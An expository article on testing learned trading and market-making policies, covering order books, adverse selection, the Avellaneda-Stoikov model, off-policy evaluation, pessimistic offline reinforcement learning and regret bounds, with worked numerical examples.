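# Testing Learned Trading and Market-Making Policies Before They Lose Real Money

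## How a learned trading policy works and how it loses money

A learned trading policy is a computer program that decides which orders to send to a market, using a rule it learned from data rather than one a programmer wrote. Some of these programs carry out a single large purchase or sale in small pieces. Others make markets, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices. Automated trading is well established, and *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) cites estimates that automated systems account for more than 60 per cent of the volume on some very active markets. With a learned program, though, the owner cannot tell how it will behave by reading its code. The owner has to test it, and the most realistic test, trading on the real market, costs money every time the program is wrong.

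### The limit order book

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders, sorted by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price that the trader will accept. It waits in the book until somebody trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order states only a quantity and trades at once against the best orders waiting on the other side. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

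| Price ($) | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 100.03 | 500 | |
| 100.02 | 300 | |
| 100.01 | 200 | |
| 99.99 | | 200 |
| 99.98 | | 300 |
| 99.97 | | 500 |

A trader pays 100.01 to buy a share immediately and receives 99.99 for selling one immediately. The two-cent gap is the spread. The midpoint, 100.00, is the mid-price, which traders use as the share's reference value.

A market order to buy 400 shares takes all 200 shares offered at 100.01 and another 200 at 100.02. The buyer pays 100.015 on average, and the lowest remaining offer is now 100.02, so the mid-price has risen by half a cent. This is market impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) separates direct impact, which comes from using up the waiting orders, from indirect impact, which comes from other traders adjusting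 to what they see. Impact grows roughly with the square root of order size.

A patient buyer could instead place a limit order at 99.99. That saves the spread, but the order joins the queue behind 200 shares and may never trade.

### Small gains and rare large losses

Now suppose a market maker adds an order to buy 100 shares at 99.99 and an order to sell 100 at 100.01. If both fill, the firm earns two cents a share, or $2. But *Optimal market making* (Guéant, 2016) points out that market makers seldom buy and sell at the same moment. In between, they hold an inventory, a net position that gains or loses value as the price moves. If the firm buys its 100 shares at 99.99 and the mid-price then drops to 99.49, it is down $50, as much as it earns from 25 completed pairs.

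The price also tends to drop just as the firm's buy order fills. The order is last in its queue, so if nobody ahead of it cancels, it fills completely only after traders have sold 300 shares at 99.99. By then no bids remain at that price, and the best bid is 99.98 unless new buyers arrive. Sometimes the seller also has early bad news and sells to whoever is bidding, which leaves the market maker with the shares. This tendency of a market maker's orders to fill just before the price moves against it is called adverse selection.

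This pattern matters for testing because a losing policy can look profitable over a short run. Suppose each trade either earns $2 or, with probability p, loses $50. The policy breaks even when p is 1/26, a little under 4 per cent. At 3 per cent it earns an average of 44 cents a trade, and at 5 per cent it loses an average of 60 cents. If trades are independent, a run of 20 at the 5 per cent rate has a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power 20) of containing no losses and making $40.

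Spooner and Savani tested simple quoting rules on recorded trading in HSBC shares from 2010. With orders of 1,000 shares each, a rule that always quoted about as tightly as the market lost an average of around 210,000 times the average market spread per day. Quoting twice as far from the mid-price gained an average of about 30,000 spreads a day, but with a standard deviation of 131,000. This difference is in the expected direction, since the tightest quotes trade most often and are the most exposed to adverse selection. However, the test does not isolate the effect of adverse selection, because the rules also cleared their inventory with market orders whenever they reached a position limit, which costs money too.

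A policy can do well on average and still hide very bad outcomes. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, trained an agent in a simulated market, fixed its policy and then let it compete with other market makers. It earned $780,000 on average. Its worst result was a loss of about $8.2 million, more than ten times the average gain. (Its best was a gain of $10.4 million, so the surprises ran in both directions.)

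### The Avellaneda-Stoikov model

The classical method for setting a market maker's bid and ask prices comes from *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008). The paper describes two sources of risk, inventory and better-informed traders, but its solution covers only inventory risk.

In their model, the mid-price s moves randomly, with no trend and constant volatility σ. Customers' orders reach a quote at distance δ from the mid-price at the rate A·e^(−kδ), so when k is large, orders drop off quickly as the quote moves away. The market maker wants high wealth at the final time T but dislikes risk, and γ measures the strength of that dislike.

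The solution has two steps. Take a trader with q shares who will not trade again before T. Under the model's assumptions, the risk of the holding is worth a deduction of γq²σ²(T − t)/2 from the trader's wealth. The deduction grows with the square of q, so each further share hurts more than the one before. Working out what the trader would just pay for one more share, and just accept for one fewer, and averaging the two, gives the reservation price:

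r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

The second step places the quotes around r, with a total spread of

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)

The first term compensates the market maker for risk. The second reflects the trade-off between earning more on each trade and trading less often, and it approaches 2/k rather than zero as the market maker's risk aversion goes to zero.

If s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5, T − t = 1 and the market maker holds one share, then γσ²(T − t) is 0.4, the reservation price is 99.6, and the spread is 0.4 + 1.29, or about 1.69. The market maker bids 98.75 and offers at 100.45. Both quotes are 0.4 lower than they would be with no inventory. The offer is much closer to the mid-price than the bid is, so under the model's arrival rates customers take the offer 3.3 times as often as they hit the bid. The market maker can therefore sell off its inventory without paying the spread.

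Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this inventory strategy with a symmetric one that quoted the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. They simulated each pair 1,000 times:

| Risk aversion γ | Average spread | Inventory strategy, mean profit (standard deviation) | Symmetric strategy, mean profit (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
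| 0.1 | 1.49 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | 3.02 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

At γ = 0.1, the market maker gives up about 5 per cent of its profit and roughly halves the variation. At γ = 1, it gives up much more profit to reduce variation. The right γ depends on how much risk the firm wants to bear.

The formulas are approximations. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk* (2011) describes the admissibility of the original quotes as an open problem and proves it for a version of the model with inventory limits. The model's assumptions matter more to a practitioner. It assumes that the price is as likely to rise as to fall after a fill, so there is no adverse selection, and that the market maker's own orders never move the mid-price. Researchers still use the model as a benchmark for learned policies, though not always carefully. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market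 Making as a Stochastic Control*, report that their agent beat it, but the benchmark formula they print differs from the one above and has no inventory term, so their result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against the original.

### Trading as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a rule that a program finds by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the market moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that maps what the program observes to the orders it places, often by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, sometimes with later rewards given less weight.

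*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. Part of its state is public: the best prices, the volumes waiting at the first few price levels, the last change in the mid-price, and the balance between buying and selling among recent market orders, new limit orders and cancellations. The rest is private and consists of the time, the agent's inventory, and the price level, size and queue position of each of its waiting orders.

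The policy's action divides up a fixed number of lots (the smallest tradable units). With five lots and three price levels on each side of the book, the action is a list of nine fractions that add up to 1. One fraction is the share of lots to hold back, two are the shares for market orders to buy and to sell, and six are the shares for the price levels. For example, an action might put one lot on each of the three buying levels and one on each of the second and third selling levels.

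The reward for a step is the cash from trades, plus the change in the value of the inventory at the mid-price, minus a penalty c·|Q|, where Q is the inventory and c is a number the designers choose. (Cheridito and Weiss write γ for c, but it is a penalty per lot held, not the γ of the previous model.) The penalty treats long and short positions equally. It lowers both the standard deviation of profits and the average profit, the same trade-off as in the table above. At the end of the session, the agent must sell off or buy back any inventory beyond a set limit.

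When Spooner and Savani rewarded an agent for plain profit, it learned to speculate on price moves with large positions. They then discounted gains from inventory while counting losses in full. With a discount of 60 per cent, a rise of ten cents on 100 shares counts as $4 and a fall of ten cents counts as −$10. On the HSBC recording, the agent trained on plain profit lost about 125,000 spreads on an average test day, with a standard deviation of 1.55 million. The agent trained on the discounted reward gained an average of 139,000, with a standard deviation of 106,000. For ING, a Dutch bank, the agent still lost money on average with the discounted reward. The order book was the same in both runs and only the reward differed, so a tester needs to know what a program was rewarded for before interpreting its profits.

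To find out which actions work, the program must sometimes take actions that do not look best, which is called exploration. In a common scheme, the program picks an action at random with some probability and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. Spooner and Savani started that probability at 0.7. Fernández Vicente started it at 0.99 and let it fall to 0.01, with 605 actions to choose from (eleven buying prices, eleven selling prices and five amounts of inventory to unload), so the agent began by quoting almost entirely at random. Random quoting is expensive. On the HSBC recording, choosing at random among Spooner and Savani's actions lost about 108,000 spreads a day. Money lost by trying an action to learn what it does is called an exploratory loss.

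Who bears the losses depends greatly on where the program's experience comes from. In online learning, the program learns from new experience that it gathers as it goes, typically with its latest policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as training on a fixed set of data produced by another policy, called the logging policy. The program adds nothing to the data and meets the real environment only after training. At a trading firm, the logging policy may be a team of people, an older program or a mixture.

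A program that practises in a simulator is learning online, because it collects fresh experience there, even though it isn't trading live. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* that every work they surveyed used online learning, though mostly in simulators or on replayed recordings.

### Why a safe test is hard to find

A policy learns the links between situations, actions and results that held when its training data was collected. Those links can shift suddenly, drift, or return to an earlier pattern, a problem called non-stationarity. Under the Avellaneda-Stoikov formulas, if volatility doubles from 2 to 4, the reservation price in the worked example falls from 99.6 to 98.4 and the spread widens from 1.69 to 2.89, so the right bid is now 96.95. A policy that learned in the calmer market and does not adjust keeps bidding 98.75.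 Bai and colleagues found no work on reinforcement learning in finance that had studied the problem formally. Researchers mostly chose their training period by experience or used whatever data they had. Large price moves are more frequent than a normal distribution would suggest, but a few quiet months of data may contain none.

Records also don't show how the market would have responded to orders that nobody sent. Suppose the next recorded event in the earlier order book was a market order to sell 100 shares, which traded at 99.99. A new policy's order to buy 100 shares at 99.99 clearly would not have filled, because it would have been behind 200 other shares in the queue. The records can't settle whether an order at 100.00 would have filled. It would have been first in line, but the whole market would have seen the new best bid. Other buyers might have matched it or bid higher, and the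 seller might have waited or sold more.

Bai and colleagues consider replaying a recording legitimate only if the state can be split into a market part, which evolves regardless of what the trader does, and a private part, such as cash and holdings, which follows from the trader's actions by a known rule. A small investor who buys a few widely traded shares comes close to meeting this condition. It is doubtful that a market maker meets either part of it. Even the private part lacks a known rule, because whether an order fills depends on queues and on other people's decisions. Cheridito and Weiss make the same complaint about backtests, which calculate what a strategy would have earned on past data. They note that the researcher has to insert the fills artificially and that other traders' responses are still missing. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and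 Limit Orders*, a full order-book recording lets a researcher model direct impact but not indirect impact. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) adds that this leaves it unclear what learning algorithms can learn once the market reacts to their trades.

Live trading would settle such questions, but errors there have immediate financial consequences, as Fernández Vicente notes in explaining the choice of a simulator. RBC Borealis, a research group at the Canadian bank RBC, says it trains its order-execution system in a simulated market for a similar reason, because the program cannot go onto a real exchange until it has learned to decide well. Academic researchers have generally avoided live markets too. An early and much-cited study of learned execution, published by Nevmyvaka and colleagues in 2006, used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq records. *A Survey of Reinforcement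 Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the study's evaluation used historical data and no live trading.

The phrase "absence of exploratory losses" can therefore refer to a firm's wish to get a good policy without paying for the mistakes that normally teach one. It can also describe the firm's records. Competent traders avoid actions they expect to lose money, so the records contain hardly any examples of those actions or their results. The wish to avoid losses thus creates a gap in the records, which makes that wish harder to fulfill because offline learning, the obvious way to avoid paying for mistakes, has only those records to learn from.

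Suppose a trading desk's staff almost always lowered their quotes after buying too much. Its records would contain thousands of cases of lowered quotes and almost none in which someone held a large position and kept bidding high. A program trained on those records has little direct evidence that bidding high is dangerous. It must estimate the value of that action from similar cases, and some of its estimates will be too high. If it then picks whichever action has the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick actions it has overrated. The records lack the losses from bidding high that would have corrected the estimate.

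## Theory of judging a new policy from old trading records

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would have earned from records produced by another policy, called the logging policy. A trading firm can use it before letting the new policy place an order. The average profit in the records is not a suitable estimate because it reflects the logging policy's choices. The firm can instead reweight the recorded results to resemble the new policy's, or fit a model that predicts the result of each action. Both methods become less reliable when the records lack trades that the new policy would make, and competent traders' records lack some of the most important ones.

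### Importance sampling

Take records of n trading sequences with H decisions each. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the logging policy took action a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new policy would. The probability of a whole sequence under the logging policy is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each decision, by μ(a|s) and by the probability that the market then moved to the next recorded state. Under the new policy, π replaces μ and everything else stays the same. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels every term that involves the market and leaves a weight:

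w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/μ(a_H|s_H)

The importance-sampling estimate of the new policy's value is the average of the recorded profits R, each multiplied by its weight:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ)/n

Weighting each recorded sequence's return R by p′/p, where p is the sequence's probability under the logging policy and p′ is its probability under the new one, gives the correct value on average. The sequence turns up with frequency p, so it contributes p × (p′/p) × R = p′R, as it would under the new policy. The market's response probabilities cancel in p′/p, so the method doesn't require a model of the market. However, they cancel only if the market still responds to a given action in a given state as it did when the desk made the records, and non-stationarity can change that response.

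The method also needs coverage. If the new policy might take an action in a state it can reach, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking it there. In symbols, μ(a|s) must be above zero wherever π(a|s) is.

Records can meet this condition and still be useless. Suppose the logging policy quotes tight (close to the mid-price) with probability 0.1 at each decision, and the new policy always quotes tight. Over five decisions, an average of one logged sequence in 100,000 matches the new policy. That sequence gets a weight of 100,000, and the rest get zero. A firm with 10,000 sequences has a 90 per cent chance of finding no match, in which case the formula gives zero. If it finds one match with a profit of $10, the formula gives $100. Even if tight quoting earned exactly $10 on every sequence, the firm would need about ten million sequences to bring the standard error down to $1.

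Each further decision multiplies that number by ten. The same problem arises a little later when the two policies mostly agree. If the logging policy makes the new policy's choice 90 per cent of the time, only about one in 38,000 sequences of 100 decisions matches the new policy throughout, and an automated market maker can make 100 decisions in minutes. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) note in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of decisions when the two policies differ significantly, and that avoiding this requires substantial extra assumptions.

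If the logging policy's probability of quoting tight is zero, the formula can't estimate the new policy's profit. Every weight is zero, so the formula returns zero regardless of how much the new policy would have made or lost. This can easily happen with an older trading program that always takes the same action in a given state, because every other action then has a probability of zero.

The direct method avoids large weights by fitting a function that predicts the profit from each state and action, then applying it to the new policy's actions. Its estimate is only as accurate as those predictions. *Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on ridesharing, also describes a doubly robust method, which starts from the prediction and uses importance sampling to correct its errors. Suppose the model predicts a $1 profit from a tight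 quote, the actual profit is $3, and the desk quoted tight in one record out of ten. Nine records contribute the prediction, $1. The tenth contributes 1 + 10 × (3 − 1) = $21, and the average of the ten is $3. With enough data, the result is right if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. But if the desk never quoted tight, the correction never applies and the estimate stays at the model's $1.

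### Overrating untried actions

Suppose a desk always withdraws its quotes a minute before a scheduled economic announcement. Its tight quotes earned $2 on average in calm minutes. A tight quote just before an announcement would have earned $2 half the time and lost $50 the other half, an average loss of $24. The traders understood this and withdrew their quotes, so the records contain thousands of calm-minute profits and none of those losses.

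If the order book still looks calm in the last minute before the announcement, a value function trained on the records will rate a tight quote at about $2 and withdrawing at $0, which is what withdrawing earned. The program therefore quotes into the announcement. Adding a countdown to its inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the records still contain no results from quoting in that minute.

The program would overrate untried actions even if its errors were as often too low as too high. Take ten untried actions, each really worth $0, and let the estimates miss by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $7.70 on average, and that is the action the program picks. (The same arithmetic flatters the best of many backtests.)

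The error then spreads because most value-based methods calculate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. An inflated estimate in one state therefore raises the estimates for every action that leads there. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (Halperin and Itkin, 2026) describes this as the extrapolation problem of offline learning, in which a program without safeguards can recommend combinations of states and actions that look very profitable in its model but barely resemble its data.

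### How much data offline learning can need

Wang and colleagues proved that well-chosen inputs and varied records are not enough in general to prevent this. Their theorem holds even under two assumptions that strongly favor the learner. First, the value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. For a market maker, such features might include inventory, the spread and the distance of its quotes from the mid-price. Second, the data vary as evenly as possible across all d features.

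With a single decision, ordinary regression then gives accurate estimates from a moderate amount of data. With H decisions and d features, some problems require any algorithm to use on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value within a fixed error 90 per cent of the time. For 20 features and ten decisions, that is ten billion samples.

The number is so large because errors compound. An algorithm values each decision using its estimate of what comes after, and in these problems each step backwards multiplies the error. The problems are otherwise simple, with two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. Finding a good policy can be just as hard as evaluating one. Wang and colleagues show this by adding a first choice between a fixed payment of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. Choosing well requires an accurate estimate of what the hard problem is worth.

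This is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that trading is one of the hard cases. But it means that good features and varied data don't by themselves guarantee a sound estimate. Wang and colleagues identify two ways to get such a guarantee. A firm can make a much stronger assumption about how well the features represent the problem, which it would struggle to verify, or it can use data that closely resemble what the new policy would produce. Theorists often measure that resemblance by dividing how often the policy reaches each state-action pair by how often the pair appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio. For the program that quotes into announcements, the ratio is infinite because the policy reaches pairs that never appear in the data.

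### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods are the usual way to handle actions whose value is uncertain because data is limited. They rank actions by a cautious estimate of their value, which is far below the ordinary estimate where records are scarce and close to it where they are plentiful.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the caution into Q, the function that estimates the value of an action in a state. While fitting the recorded rewards, it lowers the values of actions that the program currently favours and raises those of recorded actions, so an action that looks good only through extrapolation tends to lose its top ranking. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids using the values of unrecorded actions in training. It values each state by the better actions recorded in similar states, then trains the policy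 to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. Either method should make the announcement program more likely to withdraw its quotes, as the desk did.

Neuman, Stockinger and Zhang (2023), in *An Offline Learning Approach to Propagator Models*, apply pessimism to the cost of carrying out a large order. In their model, each trade moves the price at once and goes on affecting it later in the day. A trader estimates these effects from past orders, then picks a schedule of trades. A greedy trader, who treats the estimates as true and chooses the schedule that looks cheapest, may end up with one that looks cheap because of errors in the estimates. This is the same selection effect as with the ten untried actions.

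Let C(u) be the true expected cost of schedule u and Ĉ(u) its cost under the estimated model. Neuman and colleagues derive a margin Γ(u) that is wide enough, with a chosen high probability, to contain the difference between C(u) and Ĉ(u) for every schedule at once. The pessimistic trader picks the schedule û that minimises Ĉ(u) + Γ(u). Then for any other schedule u:

C(û) ≤ Ĉ(û) + Γ(û) ≤ Ĉ(u) + Γ(u) ≤ C(u) + 2Γ(u)

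The first and last steps hold because the error is no larger than the margin, and the middle step holds because û has the lowest total. So the pessimistic schedule costs at most 2Γ(u) more than any alternative u, including the best schedule, which the trader doesn't know.

The margin depends on how closely a schedule resembles past ones. Suppose a day has two trading periods, and in all 100 recorded orders the desk bought one lot in each period. These records give a much more precise estimate of the cost of an even split than of the cost of buying both lots at once. With a small stabilising term (λ = 1) in the estimate, the margin for the all-at-once schedule is about 14 times as wide. The program will choose that schedule only if the estimated saving exceeds the extra penalty.

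Pessimism keeps a policy close to past practice because the penalty depends on how much evidence there is for an action, so an excellent untried action is penalized as much as a terrible one. If the desk withdrew its quotes ten minutes before each announcement when one minute would have been enough, a pessimistic program will probably also withdraw them nine minutes too early. The guarantee is also relative to the desk's old schedule. If the records cover that schedule well, the new one cannot be much worse, but both may be expensive. If the best schedule is unlike anything in the records, Γ is large and we learn little from the bound about how close the program comes to it. The whole argument assumes that impact works the same way after the data end.

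### Offline learning in trading experiments

Neuman and colleagues tested their method on 252 simulated trading days of 78 five-minute periods, with three types of trader: one buying at a constant rate, one following a standard execution formula with inaccurate parameters, and one following price trends. They then used the records to plan an order. The best schedule, planned with perfect knowledge of impact, cost 4,500. The greedy schedule cost 5,217, or 16 per cent more, while the pessimistic one cost 4,537, less than 1 per cent more than the best.

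Those figures come from an estimator that allowed impact to differ for every pair of times in the day. When the researchers instead assumed, correctly, that impact depends only on the time since the trade, the estimates became accurate and the greedy schedule did about as well as the pessimistic one. Pessimism therefore helped when the model was too flexible for the data but added little when the model had the right structure. The test market was built to follow the model, whereas a trader in a real market doesn't know which case applies.

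Results on real prices are less favourable to the standard pessimistic methods. *Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that offline programs for choosing stocks memorise the trades that happened to be most profitable in their training data. The paper's alternative, MetaTrader, trains on altered histories as well as the real one. One alteration turns the day's biggest gains into losses, another runs prices backwards, and a third keeps only every fourth day. MetaTrader values each action at the lowest estimate from the real and altered histories. It also checks updates made on one part of the data against other parts.

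The researchers trained on daily prices from 2011 to 2018 and tested on 88 Chinese stocks and 86 Nasdaq stocks from April 2019 to April 2022, including trading costs. They compared MetaTrader with several programs, including conservative and implicit Q-learning and StockFormer, a 2023 trading program with no special protection against overestimation. The table gives total returns over the three years and Sharpe ratios (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns).

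| Method | Chinese stocks: return | Sharpe ratio | Nasdaq stocks: return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 8% | 0.23 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 64% | 0.75 | 77% | 0.76 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 102% | 0.94 | 92% | 0.87 |
| StockFormer | 124% | 1.20 | 98% | 0.93 |
| MetaTrader | 144% | 1.35 | 130% | 1.11 |

On the Nasdaq stocks, both pessimistic methods earned less than the index and had a worse Sharpe ratio. On the Chinese stocks, they easily beat the index but trailed StockFormer. Yuan and colleagues also compared predicted values with the rewards that followed. StockFormer's predictions were too high, as were MetaTrader's when it used the ordinary update rule. Taking the lowest value across the altered histories brought the predictions much closer to the actual rewards.

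The paper gives good evidence that overestimation occurs in this setting and that two well-known remedies don't reliably produce a policy that beats the market. Its evidence for MetaTrader is weaker. The researchers averaged over ten training runs, which accounts for luck in training, but every run used the same three years of prices. The data came from the StockFormer project, which kept only stocks with nearly complete records. That tends to exclude companies that disappeared during the period, and the table doesn't show the return from simply holding the remaining stocks. MetaTrader's results also depend heavily on when its altered histories are used. In a version that the researchers retrained each year, the return on the Chinese stocks fell from 184 to 84 per cent when the altered histories were used in the final stage of training as well as in the first.

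The programs also did not learn from anyone's recorded trades. They could try any purchase on the historical prices, and the software calculated the resulting cash and holdings, assuming that individual trades barely affect market prices. This removes the problem of missing actions and leaves only the problem of missing market conditions. Like other replays of recorded prices, however, it suits small investors but not market makers.

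Halperin and Itkin account more fully for actions and market impact. Their program manages 14 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, property, commodities and the euro, with daily prices from 2019 to 2025. Like importance sampling, their method reweights recorded experience, using the ratio between a price path's probabilities under the old and new policies. These probabilities differ because in their model a large investor's trades move prices.

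The researchers simulated the trading log. Half of the logging policy rebalanced towards equal holdings with some random variation, and the other half deliberately scaled those trades up or down at random. They also gave the program a forecast made by adding noise to the actual future return. At the two strengths in the table below, the forecast explained about 5 and 11 per cent of the variation in test-period returns. According to the paper, real daily forecasts rarely reach 1 per cent.

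| Test | Learned policy, Sharpe ratio | Equal holdings, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days, stronger forecast | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| 31 days, weaker forecast | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 63 days, stronger forecast | 0.53 | 0.13 |

With the weaker forecast, which was still far better than a real one, most of the advantage disappeared. The learned policy returned 9.0 per cent a year, against 10.9 per cent for equal holdings, and its slightly higher Sharpe ratio came from lower volatility. With the stronger forecast at 31 days, a simple rule that shifted holdings towards the forecast reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.23 but traded three times as much as the learned policy. The learned policy was therefore good at turning a forecast into trades without excessive trading costs. Halperin and Itkin make the same limited claim and say their figures are not an attainable track record.

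The results also call for caution because each 63-day test drew its 120 episodes from only 183 trading days, with neighbouring episodes sharing 62 of their 63 days. The program also took a key part of its decision rule from a formula containing the forecast, because this worked better than the neural network's own output. Across ten random starting points for the network, the 95 per cent interval for the Sharpe ratio ran only from 0.5254 to 0.5258. This narrow range suggests that the formula and the other fixed settings determined most of the policy, which makes this a weak test of what a program can learn from a log.

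### Hidden information

None of these three experiments used human traders' decisions. These decisions add another difficulty, because the trader may have acted on information missing from the log, such as a telephone call or a client's reputation.

Suppose a trading desk receives half of its orders from harmless customers and half from customers with better information. A tight quote earns $2 from the first group and loses $8 to the second. The trader can usually tell them apart and quotes tight to 90 per cent of the harmless customers and 10 per cent of the informed ones. The log records the quotes and profits but not the trader's judgement of the customer. Half of the logged quotes are tight, and these earn an average of $1 (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). A new policy that quotes tight to everybody would lose an average of $3 (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8).

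Importance sampling wrongly estimates a profit of $1, because tight quotes have a recorded probability of 0.5 and so each gets a weight of 2. More data would only make the firm more confident in this wrong estimate. Pessimism helps little, because it penalises actions with few records and half of these records are tight quotes. If the log included the trader's judgement, the weights would be 1/0.9 for harmless customers and 1/0.1 for informed ones, and the estimate would be the correct loss of $3.

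*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a problem is off-policy when the new policy differs from the logging policy, but that correcting for this difference doesn't by itself show what the new policy would cause. The recorded history must also contain everything that influenced both the choice and its result. Economists usually doubt that observational data meets this condition, since people's choices often depend on things the researcher cannot see. Researchers who build their own simulators have seldom had to worry about it.

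The same problem affects estimates of market impact. If a trader buys on good news and the price then rises, a researcher who can't see the news will attribute the whole rise to the purchase. Neuman and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data include the trader's signal as well as the trades. They also mention studies of annual changes to the Russell 3000 share index in which estimates of temporary impact after 2008 were often negative, as if buying pushed the price down. They suggest that the rising market of the 2010s explains this. A greedy program using such an estimate would count aggressive trading as a source of profit.

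A firm can better evaluate a new policy if a program made its old trades, because the firm can store every input and the probability of every action. Anonymous exchange data contain much less of this information and don't identify who placed an order. A firm without complete records can choose at random between the old and new policies for a while, which breaks the link between hidden information and action but requires some live trading.

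Old records can make such an experiment more precise. Li and colleagues studied this in ridesharing, where experiments usually last no more than two weeks and look for effects of 0.5 to 5 per cent. They combine two estimates of the difference between the policies. One uses only the experiment, while the other uses historical data for the old policy and the experiment for the new one. Suppose the experiment measures each policy's average profit with an error variance of 8, which gives the difference a variance of 16. If the records are plentiful enough to add almost no noise, using them for the old policy cuts the variance to about 8. But if the old policy's average profit has changed by $4 since then, the records also add a squared bias of 16. This brings the mean squared error to about 24, compared with 16 for the experiment alone.

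The best mixture depends on the size of that change, which the firm can only estimate. Li and colleagues found that a straightforward estimate works well when the change is either negligible or obvious, and a pessimistic one is safer when the change is somewhere in between. Even then, the records help only with the old policy's side of the comparison, so the firm has to trade the new policy to get its figure.

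## Theory of learning by trial with real money

Trading with a new policy produces information that past records lack, along with a profit or a loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that researchers who own a simulator can generate such information at almost no cost. A firm on a live exchange has to accept worse trades to get it. Theorists measure this cost as regret, which is how much less the learner earns in total than the best policy it is compared with.

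### Regret in market making

*Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) studies a market maker that has to learn which quotes to post. In each of T rounds, one trader arrives with a private valuation of the asset. The trader sells if the bid is at least that valuation, buys if the ask is below it, and otherwise leaves. The market maker then closes its position at the market price, which it sees only at the end of the round.

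Regret here is the expected profit of the best fixed pair of quotes, chosen with hindsight, minus the learner's expected profit. The quotes can be distances from a reference price, so a fixed pair can still follow the market. The learner's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but not if it grows in proportion to T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret of order √T is 1,000 and regret of order T^(2/3) is 10,000.

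Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the learner see the market price and whether the trader bought, sold or left, but never the valuation. They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee regret of a lower order than T^(2/3), even if prices and valuations are independent and come from smooth distributions that never change. A rough calculation shows how this rate can arise. Suppose a learner uses N rounds for tests that lose up to 1 each, then trades on estimates with an error of about 1/√N. Its total shortfall is about N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and the shortfall is then of the same order.

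If valuations can depend on the coming market price and their distribution isn't smooth, regret can grow in proportion to T. A trader whose valuation depends on the coming price is an informed trader, so this is another case of adverse selection. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues take the contrast as support for the practitioners' view that market makers need uninformed customers.

### Free and paid feedback

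A real market maker also sees the order book. Maran and Restelli (2026), in *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book*, therefore assume that the trader's valuation becomes visible whenever no trade occurs, while a trade shows only that the quote was acceptable. Because the learner gets its best information from rounds without a trade, which earn nothing, their algorithm starts with the widest possible quotes and narrows them only as the data rule out the outer prices. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T when market prices are independent draws or tend to return to an average.

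In *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book*, Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) achieved the same rate for arbitrary market prices, as long as valuations still come from one unchanging distribution. Without that condition, regret can grow in proportion to T even if the learner sees every valuation.

| What the learner sees after each round | Market prices and traders' valuations | Best guaranteed regret |
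|---|---|---|
| Market price, and whether a trade occurred | Unchanging distributions, independent of each other | T^(2/3) |
| The same | Unchanging distributions, but valuations may depend on the coming price and need not be smooth | T |
| Also the valuation, if no trade occurred | Arbitrary prices, valuations from an unchanging distribution | √T |
| Everything | Both arbitrary | T |

These are rates of growth, and the amounts of money involved can be large. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the main term in Maran and Restelli's bound is √(48·T·ln(9T/0.05)), in units of the whole range of possible prices. If that range is 100 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step), the bound after a million rounds is about 3 ticks a round, which could easily exceed all of a market maker's earnings. It falls to 0.1 tick a round only after about 1.25 billion rounds. The algorithm may do far better than its bound,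 but the bound alone doesn't guarantee a profit within any useful period.

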